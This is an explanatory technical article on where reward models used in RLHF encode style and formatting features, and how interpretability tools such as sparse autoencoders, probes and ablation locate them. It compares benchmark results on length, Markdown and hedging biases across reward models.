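# Where reward models encode style and formatting, and whether different models share the encoding

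## Reward models, their layers, and what it means to encode a style feature

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score that estimates human preference. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this stage of training, a language model called the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so the reward model learns from a set of human comparisons between responses and then scores new ones.

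The score often depends on the form of an answer as well as its content. Length, Markdown (the light markup that produces bold text, headings and lists), politeness and a confident tone can each change the score while the substance stays the same. These properties are style features, and they matter because the policy is trained to raise the score. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an incentive to optimise presentation over correctness. If a well-formatted wrong answer outscores a plain right one, training improves the policy's formatting but not its accuracy. Correcting this inside the network requires knowing where the style feature is encoded and whether a fix for one reward model could work in another.

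### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model begins as a language model that has already gone through pretraining, the base model. A language model's last step converts its final hidden state, a vector of a few thousand numbers, into a value for every entry in its vocabulary, and those values predict the next piece of text. To make a reward model, developers take that output away and attach a linear head, which consists of one weight vector w and a constant b:

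r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y the response, and h the hidden state after the last layer at the last token. The vector w is the reward direction, and the score rises as h extends further along it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as the default design, and its sample code skips any padding to find the last real token. The head could also score the hidden states at every earlier token, but in the standard recipe described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), developers discard these outputs both in training and in use.

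The training data consist of pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, a response that a human annotator or another model preferred, and a response that lost. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If y₁ is the preferred response, training minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), averaged over all pairs. For example, if the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If both scored the same, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70.

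Adding 10 to both scores changes none of these numbers, because only the difference enters the formula. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The size of a unit also varies between models. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) found that the typical gap between preferred and rejected answers was 4 to 10 units in Skywork-Reward and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, both open reward models. A half-point bonus for bold text would be small compared with the typical gap in Skywork-Reward but much larger than the gap in ArmoRM, so raw scores are a poor basis for comparing models.

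The loss does not take into account why a response won. In the example from *BiasReducer* (2026), an ordinary preferred response may be both longer and more confident than its rival, and the training signal does not separate the two. Suppose the preferred answer in the pair above contains bold text, and the model adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that does. The gap grows from 1.5 to 2.0, and the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.13. If the rejected answer has the bold text instead, the same bonus raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.31. If bold text appears more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and the pairs are otherwise alike, some bonus for bold text lowers the average loss, even if no annotator cared about it.

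Developers usually train a reward model's layers along with its head, but they can also freeze the layers and train only the head. *OR Else* describes a reward model with a small trainable head on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, which reached 60 to 61 percent accuracy on its own 8,000 training pairs (guessing gives 50). In such a model, any style information in the layers comes from the base model, and the head can only learn how to weigh it. Full fine-tuning may change that information, so for most reward models researchers have to find out where a style encoding came from.

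### The route from a pair of asterisks to the score

In Markdown, a writer makes a phrase bold by putting a double asterisk (`**`) on each side of it. Sun and colleagues generated pairs of answers with identical wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text. In one pair, about planning a surprise party, the Markdown answer has "Choose a date and time" in bold. The plain versions drop headings and bullets as well as bold, so the score gap within a pair measures the combined effect of all the markup. Measuring the effect of bold alone would require pairs that differ only in the asterisks.

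The reward model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation, including the asterisks. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models that most of the research uses have 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, transforms each token's vector separately.

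Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output from it and adds that output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream:

final hidden state = starting vector + the attention and MLP outputs of every layer

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Information that an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it, and the paper reports hints that some components do this.

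The head uses only the hidden state at the last token, and the asterisks that mark bold text may be hundreds of tokens earlier. They can affect the score only if some attention layer carries information about them forward. Describing where a model encodes bold text therefore requires both a layer and a token position. Sun and colleagues averaged their measurements over ordinary tokens and left out special ones such as the end marker, while Nadaf's layer-by-layer readings come from the last token. The two procedures could place bold text in different layers of the same model and both be right.

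### Tools for looking inside

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of a larger one. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of activations f, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … Training usually minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt state and λ sets how strongly to favour sparsity. Each learned direction, together with its activation on a given token, is an SAE feature. Sun and colleagues used Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the base model Llama-3.1-8B. It has 131,072 features per layer, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Feature 46824 in layer 0 activates on double asterisks of almost any kind, including those that only separate paragraphs. Feature 10175 in layer 3 activates on the markers around bold phrases, in both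 property listings and staff introductions. GPT-4o-mini had labelled feature 10175 as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", which doesn't mention the asterisks, so researchers need to check such labels against the text that activates the feature.

SAEs lose information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, cites an experiment that replaced hidden states in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The features an SAE finds also depend on its training text, so a style feature missing from the SAE may still exist in the model.

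A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher fits to a layer's hidden states to predict a property, such as whether the answer contains bold text. High accuracy means the information is available in that layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) repeats the standard warning that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model causally uses it.

Ablation removes part of a network's computation and runs the rest. The part removed may be a neuron, an SAE feature, or the component of a hidden state that lies along a probe's direction (null-space projection). The way SAE features are removed matters. Sun and colleagues set the chosen features to zero, decode the remaining ones, and replace the original hidden state with the result, which also introduces the SAE's reconstruction errors. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*,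 subtract only the chosen features' contribution from the original state.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. In the example from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a researcher takes an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is", inserts it into a run on "the capital of France is", and checks how far the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. For a reward model, each preference pair supplies the two inputs. According to Nadaf, inserting the rejected answer's activation into the preferred answer's run tests whether the component is necessary for the high score, while the reverse tests whether it is sufficient. Bold text is harder to patch because the asterisks add tokens, so the two runs no longer line up position by position. Patching also rests on assumptions that authors rarely state. *Position* (2026), an audit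 of interpretability papers, lists several, including that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel pathway.

### Three claims about encoding

A statement such as "this reward model encodes bold text in layer 3" can mean any of the following:

- Bold text is present in the layer. Hidden states there differ systematically between bold and plain versions of an answer, and a probe or an SAE feature can pick up the difference.
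- The score depends on bold text. Adding bold to an answer, with the words unchanged, changes r(x, y).
- Removing the bold signal at that layer changes how far apart the bold and plain versions score.

Presence is the easiest to establish and implies the least. A base model has to represent an open bold marker to predict when the closing one will come, so a reward model that gave bold text no weight would probably still contain something like feature 46824.

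Researchers can measure how much a reward model's score depends on a style feature without examining the model's layers. They score two versions of an answer that differ in that feature and take the difference. Even a precise measurement doesn't show which layer is responsible.

Only an intervention can show what removing a feature does, and the result may not match either of the other findings. The score may depend on bold text even though ablation at layer 10 has no effect, because attention has already copied the signal to later tokens or because a second direction carries a duplicate. An ablation can also change the scores without changing the preference. If it lowers the scores of the bold and plain versions by 0.5 each, the preference stays the same, since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores. The relevant measure is therefore the change in that difference.

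*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a network that encodes information it doesn't use. The network takes three numbers and has three hidden units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third number alone. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. The output depends only on the second unit. A probe recovers the 5 and the 4 perfectly, but deleting both leaves the output at 9.

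Trained networks show milder versions of the same thing. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) fitted a probe to a language model's final layer and recovered the right answer on 73.9 percent of the trials the model got wrong. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects and patched the tokens covering those objects. Patching flipped the prediction in the middle layers, where probes recovered little of the count from these tokens, but had no effect at the final layer, where probes could read the count. Choosing layers by probe accuracy would therefore have missed the ones where these tokens affected the prediction.

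Tiwari and colleagues compared what a probe finds with what affects the output, using SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They ranked the features by alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent. The gap was smaller on held-out statements, at 12.2 percent against 8.5, so it would be too strong to conclude that probe features do little. These experiments were on language and vision models, not reward models. They show that we can't infer what a layer contributes to the output from what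 a probe finds in it, and there is no obvious reason why that inference would become valid when a scoring head replaces the vocabulary output.

### What "different architecture" means

Whether two reward models share an encoding depends on how they are related, and the literature uses "different architecture" for at least three relationships.

Some reward models have the same base model and differ only in fine-tuning. The six in Sun and colleagues' main experiments all descend from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Some started from the plain version, some from Meta's instruction-tuned version, and one, URM, from another reward model in the set. They have the same layers and closely related weights, so a direction that represented bold text before fine-tuning may well represent it in all six. Sun and colleagues attribute format bias to "shared architecture-level representations". But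 the models also share pretrained weights, and the two explanations make different predictions. If someone pretrained the same architecture again from a new random start, the architecture might still lead the model to encode formatting in its early layers, but there would be no reason to expect feature 10175 to point in the same direction.

Other reward models have the same underlying design but a different scoring head. Nadaf calls Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM "architecturally different", although both are 32-layer Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward has the single linear head described above. ArmoRM has 19 outputs for separate objectives and a gating network that mixes them according to the prompt. It therefore has no single reward direction, and Nadaf uses the average of the 19 instead. Two such models could represent bold text identically in their layers, yet one could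 raise the score for it while the other lowers it.

Models differ most across families, which have different designs and pretraining. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses "family" in this sense when it supplements reward models built on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with one built on Google's Gemma-2-2B, from "a different architecture family". Hidden states have no common coordinate system across families, and feature numbers in a Llama dictionary don't correspond to those in a Gemma dictionary. When Sun and colleagues extended their work to a Gemma-based reward model, they used SAEs made for Gemma and searched again for formatting features. Their procedure worked there too, which replicates the method but doesn't show whether the Gemma and Llama models represent formatting in the same way.

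Much of the dispute about shared encodings depends on how the models being compared are related. The claim that a style feature carries over between two fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B is modest, and good evidence for it does little to show whether Llama and Gemma share the feature.

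## How reward scores respond to length, formatting and tone

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared reward scores for answers with and without six style features: bold text, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. They collected answers from seven open language models and made 200 pairs for each feature by deleting it from answers that contained it. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scored higher, with ties counting as half. A reward model that ignored the feature would have a win rate near 50 percent.

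| Win rate of the version with the pattern (%) | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (language model as judge) | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

Bold text had the most consistent effect. Six of the seven evaluators in the full test favoured it, with win rates from 77.5 to 99.25 percent, while win rates for emoji ranged from 15 to 97.25 percent. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several biases, though not formatting ones. The win rate for lists rose from 68.5 percent in FsfairX to 84 percent in OffsetBias, while the win rate for an affirmative tone fell from 59.5 to 30.5 percent. Two reward models with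 closely related weights can therefore respond to the same feature in opposite directions, so a difference in scores is poor evidence that their encodings differ.

FsfairX's preferences match its training data. In those 700,000 pairs, bold text, lists, links and an affirmative tone were more common in preferred answers, while emoji and exclamation marks were slightly more common in rejected ones. Likewise, the model's win rates are above 50 percent for the first four patterns and below 50 percent for the last two. The Bradley–Terry loss would lead us to expect this match, but only controlled training, such as the experiments in which Zhang and colleagues injected biased pairs, can establish the cause.

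A win rate shows which response a reward model prefers, but not by how much. ArmoRM's 98 percent win rate for bold text could come from a score bonus too small to affect any comparison between a good answer and a bad one.

### When style competes with correctness

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark to test whether reward models favour style over correctness. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used known answers and unit tests to pick one correct and one incorrect solution. For safety, the correct response answers a harmless question or refuses a harmful one.

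Each response then comes in three styles. GPT-4o's original answer is detailed and uses Markdown. GPT-4o also produced a plain-text version without the Markdown, and a concise version that summarises the plain text. Three correct and three incorrect versions make nine comparisons per prompt:

- Normal accuracy averages the three comparisons in which both responses have the same style.
- Easy accuracy averages the three in which the correct response is more detailed or more formatted.
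- Hard accuracy averages the three in which the incorrect response has that advantage.

Style can lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a correct one. In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

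Suppose that c is the amount by which the correct response outscores the incorrect one when their styles match, and that the favoured style adds a fixed bonus b. The correct response wins an Easy comparison if c + b > 0 and a Hard one if c − b > 0. Subtracting Hard accuracy from Easy accuracy gives

Easy–Hard gap = share of pairs in which c lies between −b and b

On this simplified account, the gap is the share of comparisons that style decides. A reward model that ignored style would have a gap of zero, and one that responded only to style would have a gap of 100 points. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.9 percent on Easy and 47.3 on Hard when Sun and colleagues tested it, a gap of 41.6 points. Their baseline results for seven reward models give the following gaps:

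| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 85.5 | 73.3 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 87.8 | 73.4 | 47.5 | 40.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7 | 75.8 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 58.0 |
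| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 87.6 | 68.2 | 39.1 | 48.5 |

The six Llama models are almost equally accurate when style is equal, at 73.3 to 75.8 percent, but the largest gap among them is nearly twice the smallest. Sharing a base model evidently doesn't determine how much a model relies on style. Even if format bias comes from representations inherited from Llama-3.1-8B, that would not by itself explain why the Tulu model relies on style so much more than URM.

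The gap is a rough measure because it mixes length with Markdown. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise version, 351 in the detailed plain version and 423 with Markdown, so two of the three style contrasts involve a large change in length. Length can also differ substantially between the plain and Markdown versions. Correct safety responses average 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without it, a larger drop than removing markup would normally cause, so GPT-4o probably cut some of the text as well. We therefore can't tell from a large gap whether a reward model responds to Markdown, word count or the extra information in a fuller answer.

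### The effect of length depends on the test

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) varied the length of solutions to grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset while trying to keep correctness fixed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers sampled one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation, to an average of 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct one and, separately, with the verbose correct one. If length had no effect, accuracy would be the same in both comparisons.

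The table gives those accuracies and two correlations between score and length. The first covers all responses in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The second compares only answers to the same prompt, using 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended AlpacaEval prompts.

| Reward model | Concise correct (%) | Verbose correct (%) | Change | Correlation, RewardBench 2 | Correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval |
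|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 | 0.611 | 0.168 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 | 0.465 | 0.088 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 | 0.296 | 0.065 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 | 0.369 | −0.061 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 | 0.267 | 0.134 |

DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it picks the correct one 83.7 percent of the time when the correct one is longer. The four newer models become less accurate when the correct solution is longer. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy falls from 81.2 to 56.2 percent, so it often scores a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

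Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection, because the developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove a preference for verbosity. All three Skywork models, from the second version of the series, penalise the longer solutions. They share a training pipeline but have different base models, which is consistent with the training data being the cause. However, the comparison doesn't include the same base models trained without the curation. The test may also be flawed, because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the longer solutions and may have introduced mistakes that would justify part of the drop in score.

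Across RewardBench 2, all five models tend to give longer responses higher scores, including the four that penalised verbose solutions on GSM8K. This is partly because the correlation between length and score is calculated across different prompts. Some prompts may call for longer answers and also get higher scores, which would produce a correlation even if length did not affect the ranking of answers to any one prompt. On the AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation was 0.316 when Fein and colleagues pooled all the prompts and 0.10 when they compared answers within each prompt. The smaller figure matters more for best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks one of several answers to the same prompt.

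AllenAI-Llama-8B is the same model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, which has an Easy–Hard gap of 46.9 points on RM-Bench. It thus favours the longer, more formatted response on RM-Bench and the shorter one on GSM8K. These results could both be right, because RM-Bench's concise chat answers are 40-token summaries and a fuller answer adds information, whereas the verbose GSM8K solutions pad an explanation that was already complete. The preference for Markdown may also outweigh a mild dislike of length. In either case, "length" covers more than one variable, and a length direction fitted to padded maths solutions need not be the one that matters for chat answers.

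### Hedging, politeness and the style of particular models

Reward scores respond more consistently to tone. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers in four sets of multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer had this hedge and the incorrect one did not, average accuracy fell by 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and by 22.6 to 30.6 points for the others. The models also tended to give wrong answers lower scores when they were hedged. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the four newer models scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without the hedge in only 0.7 to 5.6 percent of cases. Exceptions included AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged version higher in 62.6 percent of cases on one general-knowledge set.

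Politeness has a smaller measured effect, though the evidence comes from one model. When Sun and colleagues added minor politeness markers to the rejected responses in a test set, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 65.5 to 61.0 percent.

Fein and colleagues also looked for a less obvious property, resemblance to the writing of a particular language model. For a language model m, they computed the log-probability it assigns to a response, divided by the response's length in bytes, and subtracted the median of the same quantity for nine other models:

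Δs(m) = log P(m) / bytes − median over the other models

A high Δs(m) means the response is more typical of m than of the other models. They then correlated Δs(m) with the reward score over 4,800 responses to real user prompts, for ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The mean absolute correlation was about 0.1 for each reward model (0.08 to 0.12), but correlations for individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4. The largest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That correlation accounts for about 14 percent of the variance in the ranking of scores (0.37 squared), compared with roughly 1 percent for a typical pair.

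All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, although their base models come from three different families. This looks like a shared style preference, but the measure doesn't control for quality, so the text may simply be better. Familiarity with the reward model's own base doesn't fully explain the scores, since Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores correlate at −0.05 with resemblance to its base model, Qwen3-0.6B. The reward models also sometimes disagree. Text that resembles Llama-2-7B-chat's tends to get lower scores from Skywork-Llama-8B (−0.21) and higher scores from the DeBERTa model (0.16).

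### Why paraphrasing changed so little

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report a result that seems to conflict with these findings. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers, in which the chosen answer meets a particular user's stated needs and the rejected one avoids them. To check that reward models weren't relying on stylistic cues, they had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrite every answer with different vocabulary and syntax but the same meaning. The accuracy of six reward models, three from Skywork and three from InternLM2, changed by between −0.021 and +0.008, less than the sampling uncertainty of about 0.03.

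This is good evidence that those models' accuracy on the benchmark doesn't depend on exact wording, but weak evidence about how they respond to length or formatting. The paraphraser rewrote both answers in each pair. If that gave them a similar style, any style bonus would apply to both and cancel out, as it does in RM-Bench's Normal comparisons. Paraphrasing can change vocabulary and syntax without changing length or markup. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual preferences flip in both directions.

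Skywork's 8B model is 62.0 percent accurate on the original answers in the paraphrase test but averages 68.5 percent across the three subject areas in the paper's main results. This discrepancy weakens the test because it is about three times the largest paraphrase effect. Ma and colleagues also trained classifiers on style alone, using the frequency of function words or simple measures such as sentence length and punctuation. These classifiers were 61 to 65 percent accurate, which Ma and colleagues consider reassuringly low, but that is well above chance and close to the reward models' 60 to 68 percent in the paraphrase test. The answers therefore contained some style information that could help predict the benchmark's labels. However, the classifiers were trained on those labels, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that the reward models use the same cues.

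Results on paraphrasing depend heavily on what the rewriting preserves. *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 transformations to an existing benchmark, and some reward models fall below chance accuracy after minor changes to the input. Its paraphrasing prompt instructs the language model to maintain the style, so that transformation tests sensitivity to wording with style held roughly constant. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) cautions that some of the other transformations may not fully preserve meaning, so a change in score could be correct in those cases.

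### When a preference for structure is legitimate

Zhang and colleagues consider a model unbiased if the win rate is 50 percent. That standard is too strict if a reward model is meant to predict what people prefer. In their data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two language models, 38.8 percent of the preferred answers contained lists, compared with 31.7 percent of the others. Better answers may contain more lists, but a numbered list can also make a recipe or a set of instructions easier to follow. Ma and colleagues count structural clarity among the general qualities that many users want, and cite it to explain why reward models do better than chance on their benchmark without any information about the user.

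Fein and colleagues use a more useful standard, which lets a reward model favor some lengths as long as length alone doesn't lead it to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. For hedging, they say a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. Hedging should therefore raise the score of a wrong answer but not of a correct one.

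By this standard, a small bonus for lists is acceptable when two answers are equally accurate, but it is a defect when it outweighs a factual error. The Hard comparisons in RM-Bench come closest to detecting this defect. A win rate on answers with identical content can't distinguish the defect from a reasonable tie-break. Editing a reward model to bring every win rate to 50 percent would remove both the defect and the tie-break.

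## Which layers contain features and neurons that track style

Two papers from 2026 used different tools to search different reward models for features and neurons that track style. Both found them mainly in the early layers, but one of the searches did not cover the later two-thirds of the network.

### How SteerRM searches for Markdown features

Sun and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to write 1,000 candidate pairs of matched Markdown and plain-text answers, 250 each for code, maths, reasoning and general chat. For each pair, the model wrote a question and a Markdown answer, then removed the markup to make the plain version. Automatic filters discarded near-duplicate questions and plain versions with leftover markup, and a manual check of 50 random pairs confirmed that the content matched. The final set has 500 pairs, 125 per category.

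The researchers then ran each answer, together with its question, through the reward model. At each layer, the Llama Scope SAE for that layer converted the hidden state at every token into feature activations. The researchers averaged each feature's activation over the ordinary tokens to get one number per feature for each answer.

This averaging affects which features the search can find. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, 10 of which are double asterisks. A feature that activates at strength 5 on every double asterisk averages 0.25, while one that activates at the same strength on a single token near the end, where the model might register the layout of the whole answer, averages 0.025. The search therefore favours features that detect the markup characters, and we would expect to find those features in early layers.

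For each feature and each pair, the researchers subtracted the average for the plain version from the average for the Markdown version. The mean of these differences over the 500 pairs measures how strongly the feature responds to Markdown, and their variance measures how consistently it does so. After rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1 across all the layers searched, they computed

score = rescaled mean difference / (rescaled variance + ε)

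where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They kept only features that were more active on the Markdown versions.

Take two invented features and four pairs. Feature A responds a little to every Markdown answer, with differences of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Feature B responds only to code blocks, which appear in one of the four answers, so its differences are 0, 0, 0 and 4. The means are 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, and the variances are 0.005 and 3. Suppose that across all features the means run from 0 to 2 and the variances from 0 to 6, and that ε is 0.01. The scores are then:

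- Feature A: 0.25 / (0.0008 + 0.01) ≈ 23
- Feature B: 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98

Feature B has twice the average response but a far lower score. The formula gives higher scores to features that track markup found in nearly every answer, such as bullets, than to features that track markup found in only some answers.

The score also depends on the size of a feature's activations. If all of feature B's activations were halved, the mean would halve but the variance would fall to a quarter, and the score would rise from 0.98 to 1.85. Hidden states tend to grow with depth because every layer adds to the residual stream. Among features whose variance exceeds ε, those in early layers could therefore score higher for reasons unrelated to formatting. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the variance would remove most of this effect.

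### The top features in layers 0 to 9

Sun and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring features in each of the six Llama reward models and counted how many came from each layer. Most came from layers 1 to 3. The pattern was similar in all six models, whether they started from the base Llama-3.1-8B or an instruction-tuned version.

Layers 1 to 3 contain a majority of the 100 features, whereas an even spread across the ten layers searched would put about 30 there. But the count may include the same signal several times. The SAEs read the residual stream, so a direction that represents bold markers after layer 1 will probably still be there after layers 2 and 3, and each layer's SAE can have its own feature for it.

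Some of the features, such as the double-asterisk detector in layer 0, respond to little more than particular characters. Feature 49738 in layer 1 activates on Markdown headings and code blocks, mostly in software documentation. Feature 41935 in layer 3 activates on both underscores and asterisks when they mark emphasis, so it seems to track the characters' function as well as the characters themselves. Feature 20985 in the same layer activates on the asterisks and hyphens that separate lines in code comments. These separators aren't Markdown, so a feature can rank highly because it responds to a character that Markdown shares with other kinds of text.

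The feature ranking is fairly stable once there are enough pairs. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a search with 1,000 pairs found 9 of the top 10 features from the 500-pair search. A search with 100 pairs found 6 of them, and one with 50 pairs found 3. Sun and colleagues also repeated the search with 500 Markdown and plain-text pairs from RM-Bench and found 7 of the same top 10, so the leading features are not an artefact of GPT-4.1 mini's writing. However, all these searches used the same SAEs and the same formula, so a bias in either would not show up in these comparisons.

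### Why the search stopped at layer 9

The search covered only 10 of the 32 layers. Sun and colleagues took the SAEs from the base model, so they first checked how well the SAEs could reconstruct a reward model's hidden states. At each layer, they measured the mean squared error of the reconstruction, the number of active features, and the change in the reward score when the reconstruction replaced the original hidden state. They used questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

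In layers 0 to 9, the error stayed between about 0.00006 and 0.004, 34 to 50 features were active on average, and the score changed by 0.65 to 1.14 points. After layer 9, the error grew by orders of magnitude and the change in score became erratic. Even in these early layers, a change of one point is not negligible compared with Skywork-Reward's typical gap of 4 to 10 points between preferred and rejected answers, unless it shifts both answers equally.

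Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results in later layers to reward training, which they think moved those layers away from the base model, but their own comparison casts doubt on this. They ran the same SAEs on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and report that the reconstruction error and the number of active features closely match those on the reward model. If the match holds beyond layer 9, the SAEs also reconstruct the base model's later layers badly, and reward training can't be the main cause.

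The search could not have found formatting features in layers 10 to 31, such as a representation of an answer as "well organised" that combines headings, lists and short paragraphs. It also could not have found features that reward training created, even in the early layers. An SAE trained on the base model has no entry for a direction that appeared later, so that direction would end up in the reconstruction error. The claim that formatting features lie in layers 1 to 3 therefore means only that, among features inherited from the base model in the first ten layers, those that respond most consistently to Markdown are in layers 1 to 3. Researchers could search for the rest with an SAE trained on a reward model's own hidden states.

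### Neurons that correlate with length and other style features

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, searched every layer of two reward models without an SAE. They looked at individual neurons, here meaning single numbers in the output of a network component. The models were FsfairX, which has 32 layers and a Llama-3-8B base, and GRM, which has 26 layers and a Gemma-2-2B base. GRM comes from the same project as the Gemma model that Sun and colleagues tested.

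For each answer in a sample of 500 examples from RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, they measured five properties:

- length in characters
- the number of paragraph breaks
- word overlap, the share of the answer's tokens that also appear in the prompt
- the number of exclamation marks
- the number of double asterisks, as a measure of bold text

They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the activation and each property. When there are no ties,

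ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's rank on the property and its rank on the activation. Suppose four answers have lengths of 200, 500, 900 and 3,000 characters, and a neuron's activations are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 for length and 1, 3, 2, 4 for activation, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

To map the neurons, Shinoda and colleagues took the 500 with the highest ρ and the 500 with the lowest for each property. For their intervention, they chose a different number for each property, from 50 to 5,000 at each end. In both models, most of the mapped neurons for each property were in early layers, except those for word overlap in FsfairX.

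Shinoda and colleagues suggest that this exception comes from FsfairX's training data, which included a summarisation dataset in which answers naturally repeat words from the prompt. This is possible but untested. Training Llama-3-8B as a reward model with and without the summarisation data would test it. Overlap is also harder to compute than the number of asterisks, because it requires comparing the answer with the prompt. But this difficulty alone doesn't explain the exception, since the overlap neurons in GRM do not stand out in the same way.

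### Length neurons in the query projections

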